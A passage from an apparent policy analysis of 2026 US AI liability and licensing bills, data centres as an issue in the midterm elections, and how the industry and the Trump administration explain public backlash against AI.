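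The later discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would help outsiders sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties who want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

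A law could make developers pay even for damage nobody could have foreseen, which would remove a possible defence in cases like California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Developers would then have a stronger reason to look for dangers before releasing a model.

Liability works less well for the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause $1 trillion of damage, and further testing would reduce the chance of this from 2% to 1%. The expected savings are:

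For everyone: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

For the company: 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

If the tests cost $3 billion in lost sales, the company would be better off skipping them, even with full legal liability. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could cover such a loss. This is a reason to combine liability with testing, as the SAFE AI Act would.

Hashim and colleagues compare it with two other bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, which is close to the screening that Schneier and Sanders reject. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their main provisions concern loss of control and would not restore lost income or break up a company.

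None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier Senate draft that would have overridden those laws, given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. In early December, none of these bills had become law.

### AI in the midterm elections

Candidates in the November 2026 elections talked more about the local and economic effects of AI. Alexander says both parties used data centres against their opponents. In Pennsylvania, the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, called his challenger the "number one fan of data centers", while her advertisement attacked him over "data centers in our backyards". Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on building data centres.

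The Republican governor of Texas wanted data centres to protect the power grid, save water and "pay their own way". Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, called the opposition to data centres "very much a bottom up, organic movement". If she is right, politicians followed the public on this issue.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots among the issues candidates raised. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour AI safety did well.

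The legislation in Congress therefore addresses a different complaint from the one many candidates campaigned on. A voter in Michigan who wanted lower electricity bills did not necessarily vote for federal approval of AI models. Polls show that most Americans want more regulation of AI, but if the new Congress passes only a safety law, it will not have addressed families' complaints about rising electricity bills.

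### How the industry and the Trump administration explain the backlash

On electricity bills, the Trump administration has largely accepted the economic explanation. It asked technology companies to pledge that their data centres would not raise other customers' costs, and Trump continued to defend building them. This explanation also suits the industry, because a company can pay for power without changing its models.

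Officials and executives have often attributed fears about safety to scare stories instead. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI at the time, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The signatories of the November 2026 statement also accused Anthropic of seeking rules in its own interest, although many of them wanted much stricter regulation than Sacks did. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said respected people had done a lot of damage by telling stories about the end of the world.

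Scare stories may explain part of the fear of extinction, since headlines about it raised people's concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. They don't explain opposition to data centres well, because people mostly attribute that opposition to water and energy use. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that extinction was the least effective theme for mobilising people.

Supporters of AI also argue that its benefits will outweigh its drawbacks. Engagious tested a script that promised longer lives, more food, a stronger economy and a solution to AI's energy use, but participants did not believe many of the claims. Even among people who welcome data centres, only 11% mentioned progress or the future when Fox News asked them why, according to Alexander, and jobs were the most common reason. A finished data centre employs few people, so supporters who expect jobs may be disappointed.

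The administration has since become more concerned about safety than Sacks's remark suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They report that a White House group has given the leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.
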